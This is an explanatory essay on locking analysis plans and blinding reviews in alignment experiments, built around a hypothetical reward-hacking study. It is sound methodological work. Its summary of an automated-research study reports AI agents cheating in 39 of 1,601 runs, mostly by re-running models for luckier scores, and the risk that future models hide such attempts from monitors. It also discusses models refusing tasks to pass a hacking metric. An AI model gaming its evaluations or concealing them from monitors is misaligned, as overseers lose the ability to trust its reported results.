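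METR made the March correction long after it had seen the results, which is sometimes unavoidable. It recorded the date, applied the new method to older models as well, and showed how much each figure changed, so readers can judge the effect.

### When AI agents try 150 methods

Automated research makes it much easier to try many variants. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten alignment failures, including reward hacking and deception. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic in August 2026. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. Across all runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods.

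Chen and colleagues scored roughly 150 methods in a search for one failure. In the hypothetical study, the best of 150 useless methods would look about 4.7 points better than the baseline. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks had around 200 test examples on average, and with so few the apparent gain would be about 7.5 points. They therefore kept the tuning data separate from the final test data.

1. The agents optimised their methods on three to five benchmarks per failure. They saw the scores but never the test examples.
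2. The researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. They used it to choose among the methods with the highest scores in step 1.
3. They tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the responses. They selected nothing on the basis of these results.

The hidden benchmark was used to help choose the method, so it could no longer serve as a final test of that method. For a separate comparison on the benchmark, Chen and colleagues used the method that had ranked first in step 1, which beat the untrained model on all ten failures. On Petri, the chosen methods also did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length, so luck in the search can't explain the main result.

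The comparison with human researchers is weaker. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on deception, while people closed 20%. But the agents' figure averages the final results of several long searches, while the human figure averages the proposals of six people, who couldn't revise them. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. These scores also come from the benchmarks the agents had optimised, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores makes the agents' figure "biased upwards".

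The rule for rejecting harmful methods was fixed but lenient. A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's performance on any of three tests of general ability, but the tests had so few questions that only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points counted as clear. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within its own margin of error, but a drop in every case is hard to attribute to chance. Anthropic's statement that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong, as is Chen and colleagues' claim that the methods preserve general capabilities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the rule rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

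Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing the method and the reasons for it. The system froze this text before the agent saw any results, and a monitoring model checked that the code matched it. This stops an agent from inventing reasons afterwards, but it doesn't correct for choosing the best of 150 such papers.

After the runs, another check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had run the same model again hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these re-runs reached the top three for its failure, but none became a reported method. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

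## How could an analysis plan be locked for an alignment experiment?

The team running the reward-hacking study can keep trying out prompts, metrics and settings, as long as it uses tasks that won't count towards the final result. It then has to write down its decisions and make the comparison once, on new tasks and with newly trained models.

### The steps of a locked study

Suppose the team has 1,000 coding tasks and wants to know whether its new method reduces reward hacking more than ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on the same examples without the method. Both conditions start from the same model.

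1. A computer divides the tasks at random into 500 development tasks and 500 confirmatory tasks. Variants of one problem stay together, because a model tuned on one variant would find the others easier. A colleague outside the team stores the confirmatory tasks.
2. The team develops its method on the development tasks. It may try any prompt, metric or judge, and it keeps a record of what it tried.
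3. It writes the plan and the analysis code, and runs the code on invented results.
4. It locks both by registering the plan publicly and recording a fingerprint of the code.
5. It searches for good hyperparameters on the development tasks, following the procedure in the plan.
6. It records the winning settings in a dated addendum.
7. It trains new copies of the model in both conditions and tests them on the confirmatory tasks.
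8. It runs the locked analysis and reports the result, along with any deviations from the plan.

The confirmatory tasks can be used for only one test. If the team changes its method in response to a disappointing result, those tasks become development tasks, and the next test needs new tasks.

### Locking a search instead of a setting

Nobody can know the best learning rate before training anything, which seems to rule out fixing hyperparameters in advance. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the range of settings or the tuning algorithm instead. This is a decision rule like the ones Kahan and colleagues recommend for trials. The reward-hacking plan could say:

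> We search learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, one to three passes through the training data and, for the new method only, a penalty strength from 0.1 to 1. For each condition, we draw ten settings at random, train one copy with each, and score each copy on the 500 development tasks. We choose the setting whose copy has the lowest hacking rate among those that honestly solve at least 95% as many tasks as the starting model. If none qualifies, we choose the setting whose copy honestly solves the most tasks. If two settings tie, we choose the one with the lower learning rate.

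Trying ten hyperparameter settings per condition gives both conditions the same opportunity to benefit from luck, but the tuning budgets are still not perfectly equal. The new method has an extra hyperparameter, so ten draws cover its possible settings more thinly. However, the team may have spent much more time learning which ranges suit its own method than which suit the baseline. It can reduce this advantage by taking the baseline's ranges from people who use the baseline regularly.

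The team should use the search scores only to pick a setting, and not report them as estimates of how well that setting works. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) shows why. It compares two ways of searching for extra rewards that help a simulated agent learn tasks with doors and keys. Before the first search, the researchers froze the code, the list of random candidates, the search settings, the rule for choosing a winner, and every later test and random seed. One method scored higher than the other on one of the tasks, but a re-evaluation did not confirm the advantage.

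A locked rule can also turn out to be unusable. The plan for *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of reusing batches of training data, excluded any result whose best learning rate was at the edge of the tested range. Such a rule is generally sensible, because a better rate might lie outside the range. But only two learning rates remained in the final stage, so the best one was always at an edge and the rule would have excluded every result. Running the full procedure on invented results before locking the plan would probably have exposed the mistake.

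### The rest of the plan

| Item | Locked choice |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Exact version, with a fingerprint of the file |
| Prompts | Full text of every prompt |
| Primary metric | Share of the 500 tasks on which the model attempts a hack, successful or not |
| Judge | Exact model version, prompt and settings; one mark per answer |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Stay among the 500; count as neither a hack nor an honest solution |
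| Crashed tasks | Repeat once with the same seed, then treat as unreadable |
| Training runs | Ten new copies per condition; restart only after a hardware fault |
| Test | Two-sided permutation test on the hacking rates of the 20 copies |
| Decision | Claim a reduction only if p < 0.05, the new method has the lower hacking rate, and its share of honest solutions is at most 3 points lower |

The last condition prevents a model from passing the test by refusing difficult tasks. The trained model that refused 50 tasks in the earlier example would fail this condition, because it solved 74% of tasks honestly, compared with the baseline's 80%. Adding a condition cannot raise the false-positive rate, because it only makes a claim harder to establish.

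The analysis includes copies whose training goes badly, just as a trial's analysis includes patients who stop taking the drug. If the new method makes training unstable, that instability is part of its effect.

The team should check the judge against human marks before the lock, using development answers from both conditions. A hundred answers per condition would contain only about 20 hacks, too few to distinguish a judge that catches 90% of them from one that catches 75%. About 500 per condition would be enough.

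The plan calls for ten copies per condition because separately trained copies differ. With the figures from the previous section, the measured rates of individual copies have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so the difference between two averages of ten copies has a standard error of 2.7 × √(2/10) ≈ 1.2 points. If the method lowers the hacking rate from 20% to 16%, the team has just under a 90% chance of getting a significant difference. With three copies per condition, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20 = 0.10, however well the method works. The computer should assign the 20 seeds to the two conditions at random, which gives the permutation test the same justification as in a clinical trial.

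Research on emergent misalignment shows how much results can vary between training runs. Models with emergent misalignment misbehave in many ways after training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment that was consistent across random seeds in only two of 12 openly available models.

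A fixed threshold is especially useful when results are mixed. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a language model represents a choice internally before making it. The plan required a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to beat all four comparison methods, with the 95% confidence interval for each difference above zero. The probe met this threshold against only one method, which it beat by 2 percentage points (0.7 to 3.8). The researchers reported that their main hypothesis had failed and did not run the follow-up tests that depended on its success. Without the threshold, they could have presented the one successful comparison as a positive result.

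### Proof of what was locked, and when

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. A team can therefore publish the hash of its code, keep the code private until the study is finished, and then prove that it released the same version.

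A hash doesn't prove when the file existed. To prove that, the team needs a time-stamp from a service it doesn't control, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) recorded its predictions with time-stamps and hashes in its own repository, and it states that these are local records. Such records help honest researchers keep track of their decisions, but outsiders have to trust that the records are accurate.

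*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Its researchers hashed their 900 questions on 22 May 2026, before putting any to a model, and registered the plan with OSF five days later. They also published the hash of the frozen code. The original record of changes is in a private repository, but reviewers can request it and use the hash to check what they receive.

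Software can enforce a lock too. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents plan a year of experiments they cannot undo, the software blocked the main run unless the hashes of 167 files matched the locked ones. It also checked the prompts, the identities of the models and the commitments to random seeds. This is more reliable than memory, because a researcher who fixes a small bug may not notice that she has changed the experiment. But the lock did not cover the plan itself. The researchers later recorded the hashes of the planning documents from a version they had made public before the run.

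After the lock, the team keeps a log of deviations. Each entry should give the date, the change, the reason, and whether anyone had seen confirmatory results by condition. Where possible, the report should show the result with and without the change. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models leave out important medical information, does this in a table comparing each registered test with the one the researchers ran. The registered analysis averaged the scores within each scenario and excluded empty answers, while the one they ran used individual answers and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a high omission score. Under the registered analysis, five of the six models met the criterion for harmful omission, but GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). Counting an empty answer as an omission is reasonable, but readers should know that the conclusion about GPT-5.2 depends on it.

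Some tests can't be scored, for example because a measuring instrument fails its own check. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during training, listed every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never reclassified an unscoreable prediction as passed or failed. This prevents a team from counting a broken test as a success.

The log should also record changes of interpretation. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) trained 32 models and registered a comparison between true and false texts. Once the researchers knew the result, they decided that the relevant distinction was between attested and fabricated content. They kept the registered comparison, metric and test, and disclosed the new interpretation. The p-value is therefore still valid, but the new explanation needs its own test.

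### What existing templates add

Vaccaro designed a registration form for experiments with AI agents. It requires the exact version of each model, the date of access, the settings for generating answers, and the full prompts. The date is needed because a provider can change a model's behavior without changing its name. For a model whose weights are public, researchers also give the hash of the weights file and any compression they applied.

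On her form, researchers also report the pilot history, meaning how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts isn't necessarily wrong, but the team may have registered the one that gave the expected pattern. The history is still useful in the reward-hacking study, because the confirmatory tasks correct for luck on the development tasks but don't show whether the result would hold with the other 14 prompts.

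For studies that proceed in stages, researchers write the decision rules in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, they give the model 500 more tokens of context if its pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions if its accuracy is above 90%. To check whether a result holds across several models or prompts, they list all the models or prompts beforehand and report the results for every one.

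Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) proposed a shorter, two-part form in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. Before training anything, researchers complete the first part, which covers the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the metrics and the baselines. They complete the second part after choosing a model but before testing it. It records the method, seeds, hyperparameters, computing budget, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first part. The plan and addendum of the reward-hacking study divide the work in much the same way.

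Fixing the metric early matters because the same model can look excellent or mediocre depending on the metric. Hofman and colleagues cite earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post. Predictions of whether a post would get at least ten shares were close to 100% accurate, mainly because few posts get that many. Predictions of the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation.

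Six PhD students tried the form. Each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Beforehand, they received data with the outcomes shuffled. Like a statistician with pooled data, they could inspect each variable but not see which ones predicted the outcome.

Several students treated the first part as a list of options rather than a commitment, and the researchers had to remind them to choose. One student registered a plan to fill in missing values with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, and kept to the plan. Five of the six students saw benefits in the procedure. But when the researchers asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described changing the model and using the test data again, which the procedure is meant to prevent.

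With six students and no comparison group, the trial can't show that the form reduces bias. It suggests that a form isn't enough on its own, since half the students misunderstood its central rule minutes after using it. In the reward-hacking study, having a colleague store the confirmatory tasks makes that mistake harder to make.

### From workshops to individual registrations

Workshops at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020 and 2021 invited papers that reviewers would accept or reject before the experiments took place. Other fields call this format a registered report. It can reduce the bias against negative results, but it needs qualified reviewers at an early stage, whereas ordinary registration only needs someone to time-stamp a document.

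Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) noted in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* that the 2021 workshop and a similar one at a 2019 computer vision conference had apparently led to no publications and no change in practice, although the 2021 workshop's website had promised papers.

By 2026, some teams were registering studies on their own. In alignment research, *Alignment Backfire* (2026) examines how safety instructions affect groups of AI agents in 16 languages. Its first study was exploratory. The researchers registered the plan for the second between its exploratory and confirmatory stages, and the plan for the third before collecting data. They updated the plan for the fourth twice because they had to substitute models. These examples show that registration is practical, but not how common it is, since researchers who never registered a plan have nothing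 to report about it.

### What a trial of AI and laboratory skills had fixed

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to a clinical trial. It tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could also be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resembled producing a virus. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks.

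| Decision | When the team made it |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome and a one-sided z-test | Before the participants started |
| Fisher's exact test instead of the z-test | After the start, before unblinding |
| A threshold five times lower for success at virus production | After the last session, before unblinding |
| Most subgroup analyses | Before unblinding |
| A model that combines the results of all five tasks | Post hoc |

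In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

Switching from a z-test to Fisher's exact test was safe because the team could see the need for it without knowing which arm each success came from. A z-test relies on an approximation that fails when successes are rare, and there were only nine in total. Fisher's exact test, a kind of permutation test, doesn't need that approximation.

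Lowering the threshold was a bigger step, because virus production is part of the primary outcome. In a drug trial, E9 would require a protocol amendment for this change. Hong and colleagues explain that they could give participants only small amounts of material, and that they based the new threshold on what their own staff achieved. The investigators, statistician and analysts didn't know the arm assignments, and staff assessed samples from both arms in mixed batches. If AI access made no difference, nobody could have used the pooled results to favour one arm. Still, reporting the result under the original threshold as well would have let readers check whether the change mattered.

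The abstract also reports that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate comes from the post-hoc model, which the team chose from four candidates based on how well each predicted held-out data. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the abstract correctly labels the analysis as post hoc. The estimated benefit is a reasonable hypothesis to test in the next trial.

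Hong and colleagues' plan also set the main comparison as the one among everyone randomised, where 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of the internet arm (p = 0.059). The difference was larger among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, at 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), but because of the plan this was not the main result. They didn't correct for testing four individual tasks. With a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125, neither result would have been significant.

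Registration couldn't make up for the small number of successes. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result therefore doesn't rule out that AI helped, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

An independent statistician assigned participants using public random numbers from the US standards agency NIST, and the team had registered in advance which future numbers it would use. The reward-hacking team could easily divide its tasks and assign its seeds the same way, so that nobody could suspect it of trying several random splits and keeping the best.

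### Are experiments too cheap to register?

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration is useful when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. They think it works in other fields because high costs limit how many experiments a researcher can run. Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when trying another version is so easy. She adds that reanalysing published studies also costs almost nothing, and that medical researchers widely register their plans for these reanalyses.

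She is right about the danger, but her reply doesn't fully answer the related objection that people can run the experiment first and register it afterwards. On Vaccaro's form, researchers confirm that they haven't begun collecting data and disclose their pilot tests. A dishonest researcher can lie about both, although making a false statement on a dated form is riskier than saying nothing.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stronger approach, registering a study of a model that doesn't exist yet. The plan states which future models are eligible, how to choose among them, and the share of invalid answers above which the researchers discard a model and move to the next. The proposal relies on the observation that results obtained by trying many analyses on one model often disappear on another.

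The reward-hacking team could commit to repeating its comparison on the next open model from a named developer. It would have to wait for the release, and a failure would be ambiguous because a method can work on one model and not on the next. A failure would still be worth knowing about if the claim is about training methods in general. An easier option is to have someone write the confirmatory tasks after the plan is locked.

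### Exploration, arbitrary choices and open code

Some of the most interesting findings about AI models came from researchers who noticed something unexpected. Vaccaro replies that registration allows exploration as long as researchers label it. Søgaard and colleagues, who present the arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, warn that supervisors may steer their students towards safe hypotheses if registered work becomes more prestigious. Labelling exploratory work wouldn't prevent that, so journals and conferences would have to keep accepting good exploratory papers.

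The dialogue also contains a good argument for letting researchers change their minds openly. Ann and Bob both expect one technique to beat its rivals, and both find that a different one wins. Ann publishes that finding as if she had predicted it, which misleads readers about what she expected. Bob keeps looking for data sets until he has three on which his favourite wins, so his paper misleads readers about which technique works best. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should be able to reclassify a registered study as exploratory, which would give Ann an honest way to publish and Bob less reason to search for favourable data sets.

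A registered plan covers just one of thousands of reasonable combinations of model, prompt and settings. This is another objection to registration, but it also applies to unregistered studies. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of combinations and a rule for combining the results. For example, the reward-hacking team could lock three prompts and two judges, average each copy's hacking rate over the six combinations, and run one permutation test on the averages. This requires more evaluation but no extra training.

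Machine-learning researchers often publish their code, which lets anyone rerun the experiment. Rerunning it shows only that the reported analysis gives the reported result. If the researchers tried 14 other prompts and abandoned them, a rerun won't reveal that, though some consider published code enough. A sceptical reader could try other prompts, but few reviewers have the time, and few can afford to when each condition needs ten training runs.

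### Which experiments need a registered plan?

Søgaard and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that registration achieves its aims in language technology research. Researchers might register only what they are confident will work. They might defend a hypothesis more stubbornly after stating it in public. They might also register ideas quickly to claim them and then never do the experiments, while other researchers avoid those ideas.

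An embargo largely removes the last problem, because nobody can use a hidden registration to warn off competitors. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four studies of a language model tuned for questions about longevity. The fourth was registered with OSF, but the plan stayed private until publication. As Søgaard and colleagues note, a hidden plan can't stop two groups from doing the same work, but that seems a minor drawback, since a second study would serve as a replication.

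The worry about stubbornness is plausible, but a specific plan leaves researchers less room to be stubborn. The threshold in *Before the Choice* kept its researchers from claiming a different result, even if they had hoped for one. Some of the other drawbacks apply only to the system Søgaard and colleagues have in mind, in which reviewers must approve each plan before the work begins. Researchers can time-stamp a plan without taking up any reviewer's time.

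They propose requiring registration only for confirmatory research where a false positive could do serious harm, such as work on medical or legal applications. They argue that in other research, people can quickly repeat and correct each other's experiments, and that the benefits of stricter rules would not justify the loss of true discoveries. They also suggest that training very large models may need registration, because few people can repeat it.

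By this standard, many alignment experiments don't need a registered plan. A researcher who spends a week looking for new kinds of reward hacking should be free to follow whatever she finds. But if a company will cite the reward-hacking study as a reason to release a model, the study should have a locked plan, because a false positive would lead people to trust a safeguard that doesn't work, and outsiders often can't repeat the training to check the result. To carry out the plan, the team will need at least a second set of tasks and 20 more training runs.

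## How could researchers check model outputs without knowing which condition produced them?

Even a complete plan with tested code can fail on answers that nobody expected. In the reward-hacking study, ten copies of the model in each condition attempt 500 confirmatory tasks, which gives 10,000 answers. The parser, the program that extracts the code from each answer, may accept only one block of code and reject answers that contain two. The judge may mark every deleted test as a hack, including tests that the user asked the model to delete. Some answers are also ambiguous. For example, a repair that works only for the test inputs could be a hack or a poor attempt.

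The team should fix such faults, but a fix can change the result. A blinded review, like the one in clinical trials, would let the team decide on the fixes before it knows which answers came from the new method.

### Reading the answers without their labels

The review happens after the copies have answered the confirmatory tasks and before the statistician runs the locked analysis. A person or program called the key holder keeps the list of which condition produced each answer.

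1. The key holder gives every answer its own random code, removes copy numbers, file names and times, and shuffles the answers.
2. The key holder draws 300 answers at random and adds some that the parser or the judge couldn't handle.
3. Two reviewers read these answers separately and list every case that the planned rules don't settle.
4. The reviewers agree on changes to the rules and record what they saw, what they decided and why.
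5. A programmer corrects the parser or the judge's instructions and runs the new code on all 10,000 masked answers, without calculating any hacking rates.
6. The team locks the revised plan and code.
7. The key holder releases the labels, and the statistician reports the result under the revised rules and under the original ones.

If a fault affects 1% of the answers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Such a fault could shift the comparison by two percentage points if all the affected answers came from one condition. Reviewers would probably miss a fault that affects one answer in a thousand, but it could shift the comparison by at most 0.2 points.

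The team can find most faults earlier by checking the development answers, where it is allowed to see the labels. It can then use the masked review to look for any that remain.

Reviewers may find that the planned metric doesn't work at all. Proschan describes a tuberculosis trial whose investigators examined scans without knowing who had received which treatment, and saw that they couldn't measure their planned outcome. They replaced it with one they could measure.

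Proschan also describes an exclusion that a review shouldn't allow. In an Ebola trial, someone suggested leaving out patients who died early, because they may have been too sick for any treatment to help. Proschan objected that the treatment might have killed them. The team instead used the pooled data to find out which characteristics at the start predicted an early death, and focused on the patients at low risk. The reward-hacking team likewise shouldn't drop the answers that crashed, because the new method may have caused the crashes. It could instead identify the kinds of task that often crash and analyse the others separately.

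An AI model could read all 10,000 answers. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a study of how well AI models predict people's decisions from interviews, used AI models to audit the transcripts. One audit recorded what a transcript contained before the auditor was shown the right answer or the prediction, and another used that information to explain the errors. A second AI model repeated both audits, starting with the blind one. This order is easy to enforce with AI reviewers because each can start without any memory of earlier work. But AI judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, so the reviewer should come from a different family than the model under test.

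If the reviewers change the judge's instructions, the team has to repeat its check against human marks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports such a check, in which an AI judge labelled the reasoning behind 491 reward hacks as open or deceptive, and a person working blind agreed with it on 93.3% of a random sample of 150. All 491 hacks came from a single trained model, so the check can't show whether the judge makes the same mistakes in two conditions. The 300 answers in the masked review are too few to compare the judge's mistakes between conditions, so the team would again need about 500 human-marked answers per condition.

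### Who keeps the key?

Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, a blog post on blinding in psychology, concludes that blinding needs at least a data manager to mask the data and a separate analyst to design the analysis. In the trial of AI and laboratory skills, Hong and colleagues divided the work further. The independent statistician loaded the allocation table directly into a database that hid the arms from the staff. Two couriers who knew which arm each participant was in collected the samples but had no part in designing the study, assessing the samples or analysing the data.

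In an alignment team, the engineer who trains the copies can't avoid knowing the conditions. She could hold the key and stay out of the review, as the couriers did. The reviewers would then lose the person who best understands why an answer looks odd. Trial statisticians said something similar about blinding. She could still answer written questions about the software that aren't about a particular condition. The colleague who stores the confirmatory tasks could also hold the key, or two small teams could hold each other's keys.

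Even a team of two can divide the information. Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory needed two frequencies to calculate their result on a particle called the muon. According to *Muon g-2*, a review of this research, no one on the team was allowed to work on both, and the people who measured one frequency kept a constant offset secret from everyone else. In the reward-hacking study, one person could keep the labels without opening the answers, while the other could read the answers without seeing the labels.

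A script can do most of the key holder's work. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes a similar plan for a physics experiment. A program would draw a secret offset, encrypt it, add it to the microwave frequency the physicists set, and hide the frequency display. After the measurements, the physicists would deposit the encrypted offset with someone outside the collaboration.

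For the reward-hacking study, the script would assign the random codes, write the masked answers to one folder and encrypt the list of labels. An outsider would keep the password and release it only after receiving the hash of the locked code. The script should also publish a hash of the labels, so that nobody can replace them later. It must add a long random string to the labels before hashing them, because a computer could otherwise hash all 184,756 ways to divide 20 copies into two groups of ten and find the match within seconds.

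The script doesn't control the original answers. If they stay on the training server in folders named "baseline" and "new method", anyone who can open those folders can undo the masking. The team would have to restrict access to them and log every visit.

Automatic scoring can also reveal outcomes too early. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), researchers had intended to evaluate nothing until all 60 training runs were complete, but their software scored each model as it finished. They saw outcomes before they corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448 and before they reached their verdict. They disclosed this and reported that they had not changed the scientific plan in response to the outcomes. A script that sent every score straight to an encrypted file would have prevented the problem.

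### How answers reveal their condition

Even without labels, outputs can reveal which condition produced them, as orange urine would reveal a patient's group in the migraine trial. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) compared AI systems with human interpreters who translated English speech into Chinese. Raters received human and machine transcripts in mixed batches, but experienced raters could probably recognise the weaker systems by their unintelligible passages and other typical errors. A detailed scoring guide limited how far a rater could favour one side, though it couldn't rule out bias.

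Two versions of one model are usually harder to tell apart than a person and a machine, but the new method is meant to change the model's behavior, and some of those changes will be visible. In the earlier example, the trained model refused 50 of 500 tasks and the baseline refused none. Any refusal therefore reveals which condition produced it, and reviewers who discuss how to count refusals know which condition they are helping. The locked plan already contains a rule for counting refusals, so the reviewers shouldn't revisit that rule.

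The length of an answer is a weaker clue. If the new method makes answers longer by half a standard deviation, a reviewer who guesses the condition from one answer's length will be right about 60% of the time. But if he can see which 500 answers came from the same copy, he can compare average lengths. Each copy's average has a standard error of 1/√500, or about 0.045 standard deviations. The half-standard-deviation gap will then separate the two groups of copies almost perfectly, unless copies in the same condition also differ a lot in length. Every answer therefore needs its own code, so that reviewers can't tell which answers came from the same copy.

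The team can estimate the effect from the pooled total even if no single answer reveals which condition produced it. The team knows from development that the baseline hacks on about 20% of tasks. If the rate across all 10,000 confirmatory answers is 18%, the rate with the new method must be about 16%. In the migraine trial, this kind of estimate was very imprecise. Here, the average over 20 copies has a standard error of 2.7/√20 ≈ 0.6 points. The estimated effect is twice the difference between that average and the baseline rate, so its standard error is 1.2 points, the same as for a direct comparison between the conditions. A team that knew the baseline rate exactly would therefore learn as much about the size of the effect from the total as from the labels. In practice it would learn somewhat less, because the confirmatory tasks may be slightly harder or easier than the development tasks.

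The total doesn't show which answers came from the new method. But a team that expects a disappointing result may search longer for faults that make its method look bad. If the reviewers see only 300 random answers, their estimate of the effect has a standard error of about 4.4 points, which is too large to reveal an effect of 4 points.

| What reveals the condition | Partial remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
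| File names, times and order | A script assigns random codes and shuffles the answers | Only the key holder can trace a fault to one copy or machine |
| Formatting and length | The script puts all answers in the same layout and removes word counts | The original layout may be what broke the parser |
| Style of the explanations | Reviewers see only the code that the model wrote | They miss explanations in which the model admits cheating |
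| Refusals | The team fixes the rule before the confirmatory test | The rule may not suit an unexpected kind of refusal |
| Pooled totals | Reviewers see only a sample | Rare faults stay hidden |

None of these remedies is complete, so the team should measure how well the blinding worked. Reviewers can record a guess about each answer's condition, and the key holder can count the correct guesses after unblinding. With 300 guesses, chance alone would rarely produce more than 56% correct.

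*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) reports a different set of checks on its blinding. Across 1,885 pairs of outputs, the rater showed no preference for one side of the screen and no drift over time, and judged repeated pairs the same way every time. These checks show that the rater was consistent, but not that the rater couldn't recognise which model had produced an output, since someone who always recognised and preferred one model would also pass.

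If reviewers can recognise the conditions, a permutation test on their revised metric no longer guarantees a 5% error rate, for the reasons Posch and Proschan gave for trials. A test under the original rules keeps that guarantee, because the team locked those rules before anyone saw the confirmatory answers.

### Shuffling training runs instead of answers

The permutation test in the locked plan compares the 20 copies rather than their 10,000 answers, because the 500 answers from each copy are repeated measurements of a single training run. For the same reason, Proschan's test on the stop-smoking trial exchanges the labels of communities rather than individual smokers.

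Suppose the new method does nothing, and separately trained copies differ by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier calculations. If the team treats all the answers as independent, it calculates a standard error of 0.8 points for the difference between the conditions, when the true value is 1.2 points. A test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 19% of the time. More tasks make this worse, because they shrink the calculated standard error but not the differences between copies. With 5,000 tasks per copy, the false-positive rate would be about 59%.

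Shuffling the labels of whole copies avoids this, but it requires enough copies.

| Copies per condition | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |

With three copies per condition, a one-sided test reaches 0.05 only if every copy trained with the new method hacks less than every baseline copy. A single exception raises the p-value to 0.10. With five copies per condition, any of the 12 most favourable assignments out of 252 counts as significant, so a result can be significant even if the two conditions overlap somewhat. Five copies per condition seems a reasonable minimum for claiming an effect, though the expected size of the effect may require more.

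*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) shows that clustering can also occur without any training. Its researchers had a language model play each instance of a game several times. They warned in their plan that the repeated games were not independent, and that confidence intervals that ignored this would be too narrow.

For each reshuffle, the software should repeat the whole analysis, including any step that depends on the data or the labels. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) explains this for machine-learning studies that follow people over time. If the locked analysis chooses a cut-off from the data, the software must choose it again after every reshuffle so that the p-value accounts for that choice. The p-value can't account for choices researchers made after seeing earlier results while developing the analysis.

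If the team trains ten pairs of model copies, with one copy per condition in each pair, the software must swap labels only within pairs, just as the migraine trial's test reshuffles them only within each clinic. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.001.

### How physicists debug without seeing the answer

Many physicists who measure one property of a particle hide the result from themselves until they have looked for errors in their equipment and software, since they have no treatment labels to hide. *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014) describes this practice, called blind analysis, as widespread in particle physics, and refers readers to a 2005 review by Klein and Roodman for the details.

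The main reason to hide the condition is that people search for errors unevenly. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a physicist who compares a result with the accepted theory, looks for a bug if they disagree, and keeps fixing bugs until they agree. Each bug may be real, but the physicist stops when the result looks right, so any remaining errors are more likely to move the result towards the expected value. An alignment team does the same if it examines its judge only when its method seems to have failed.

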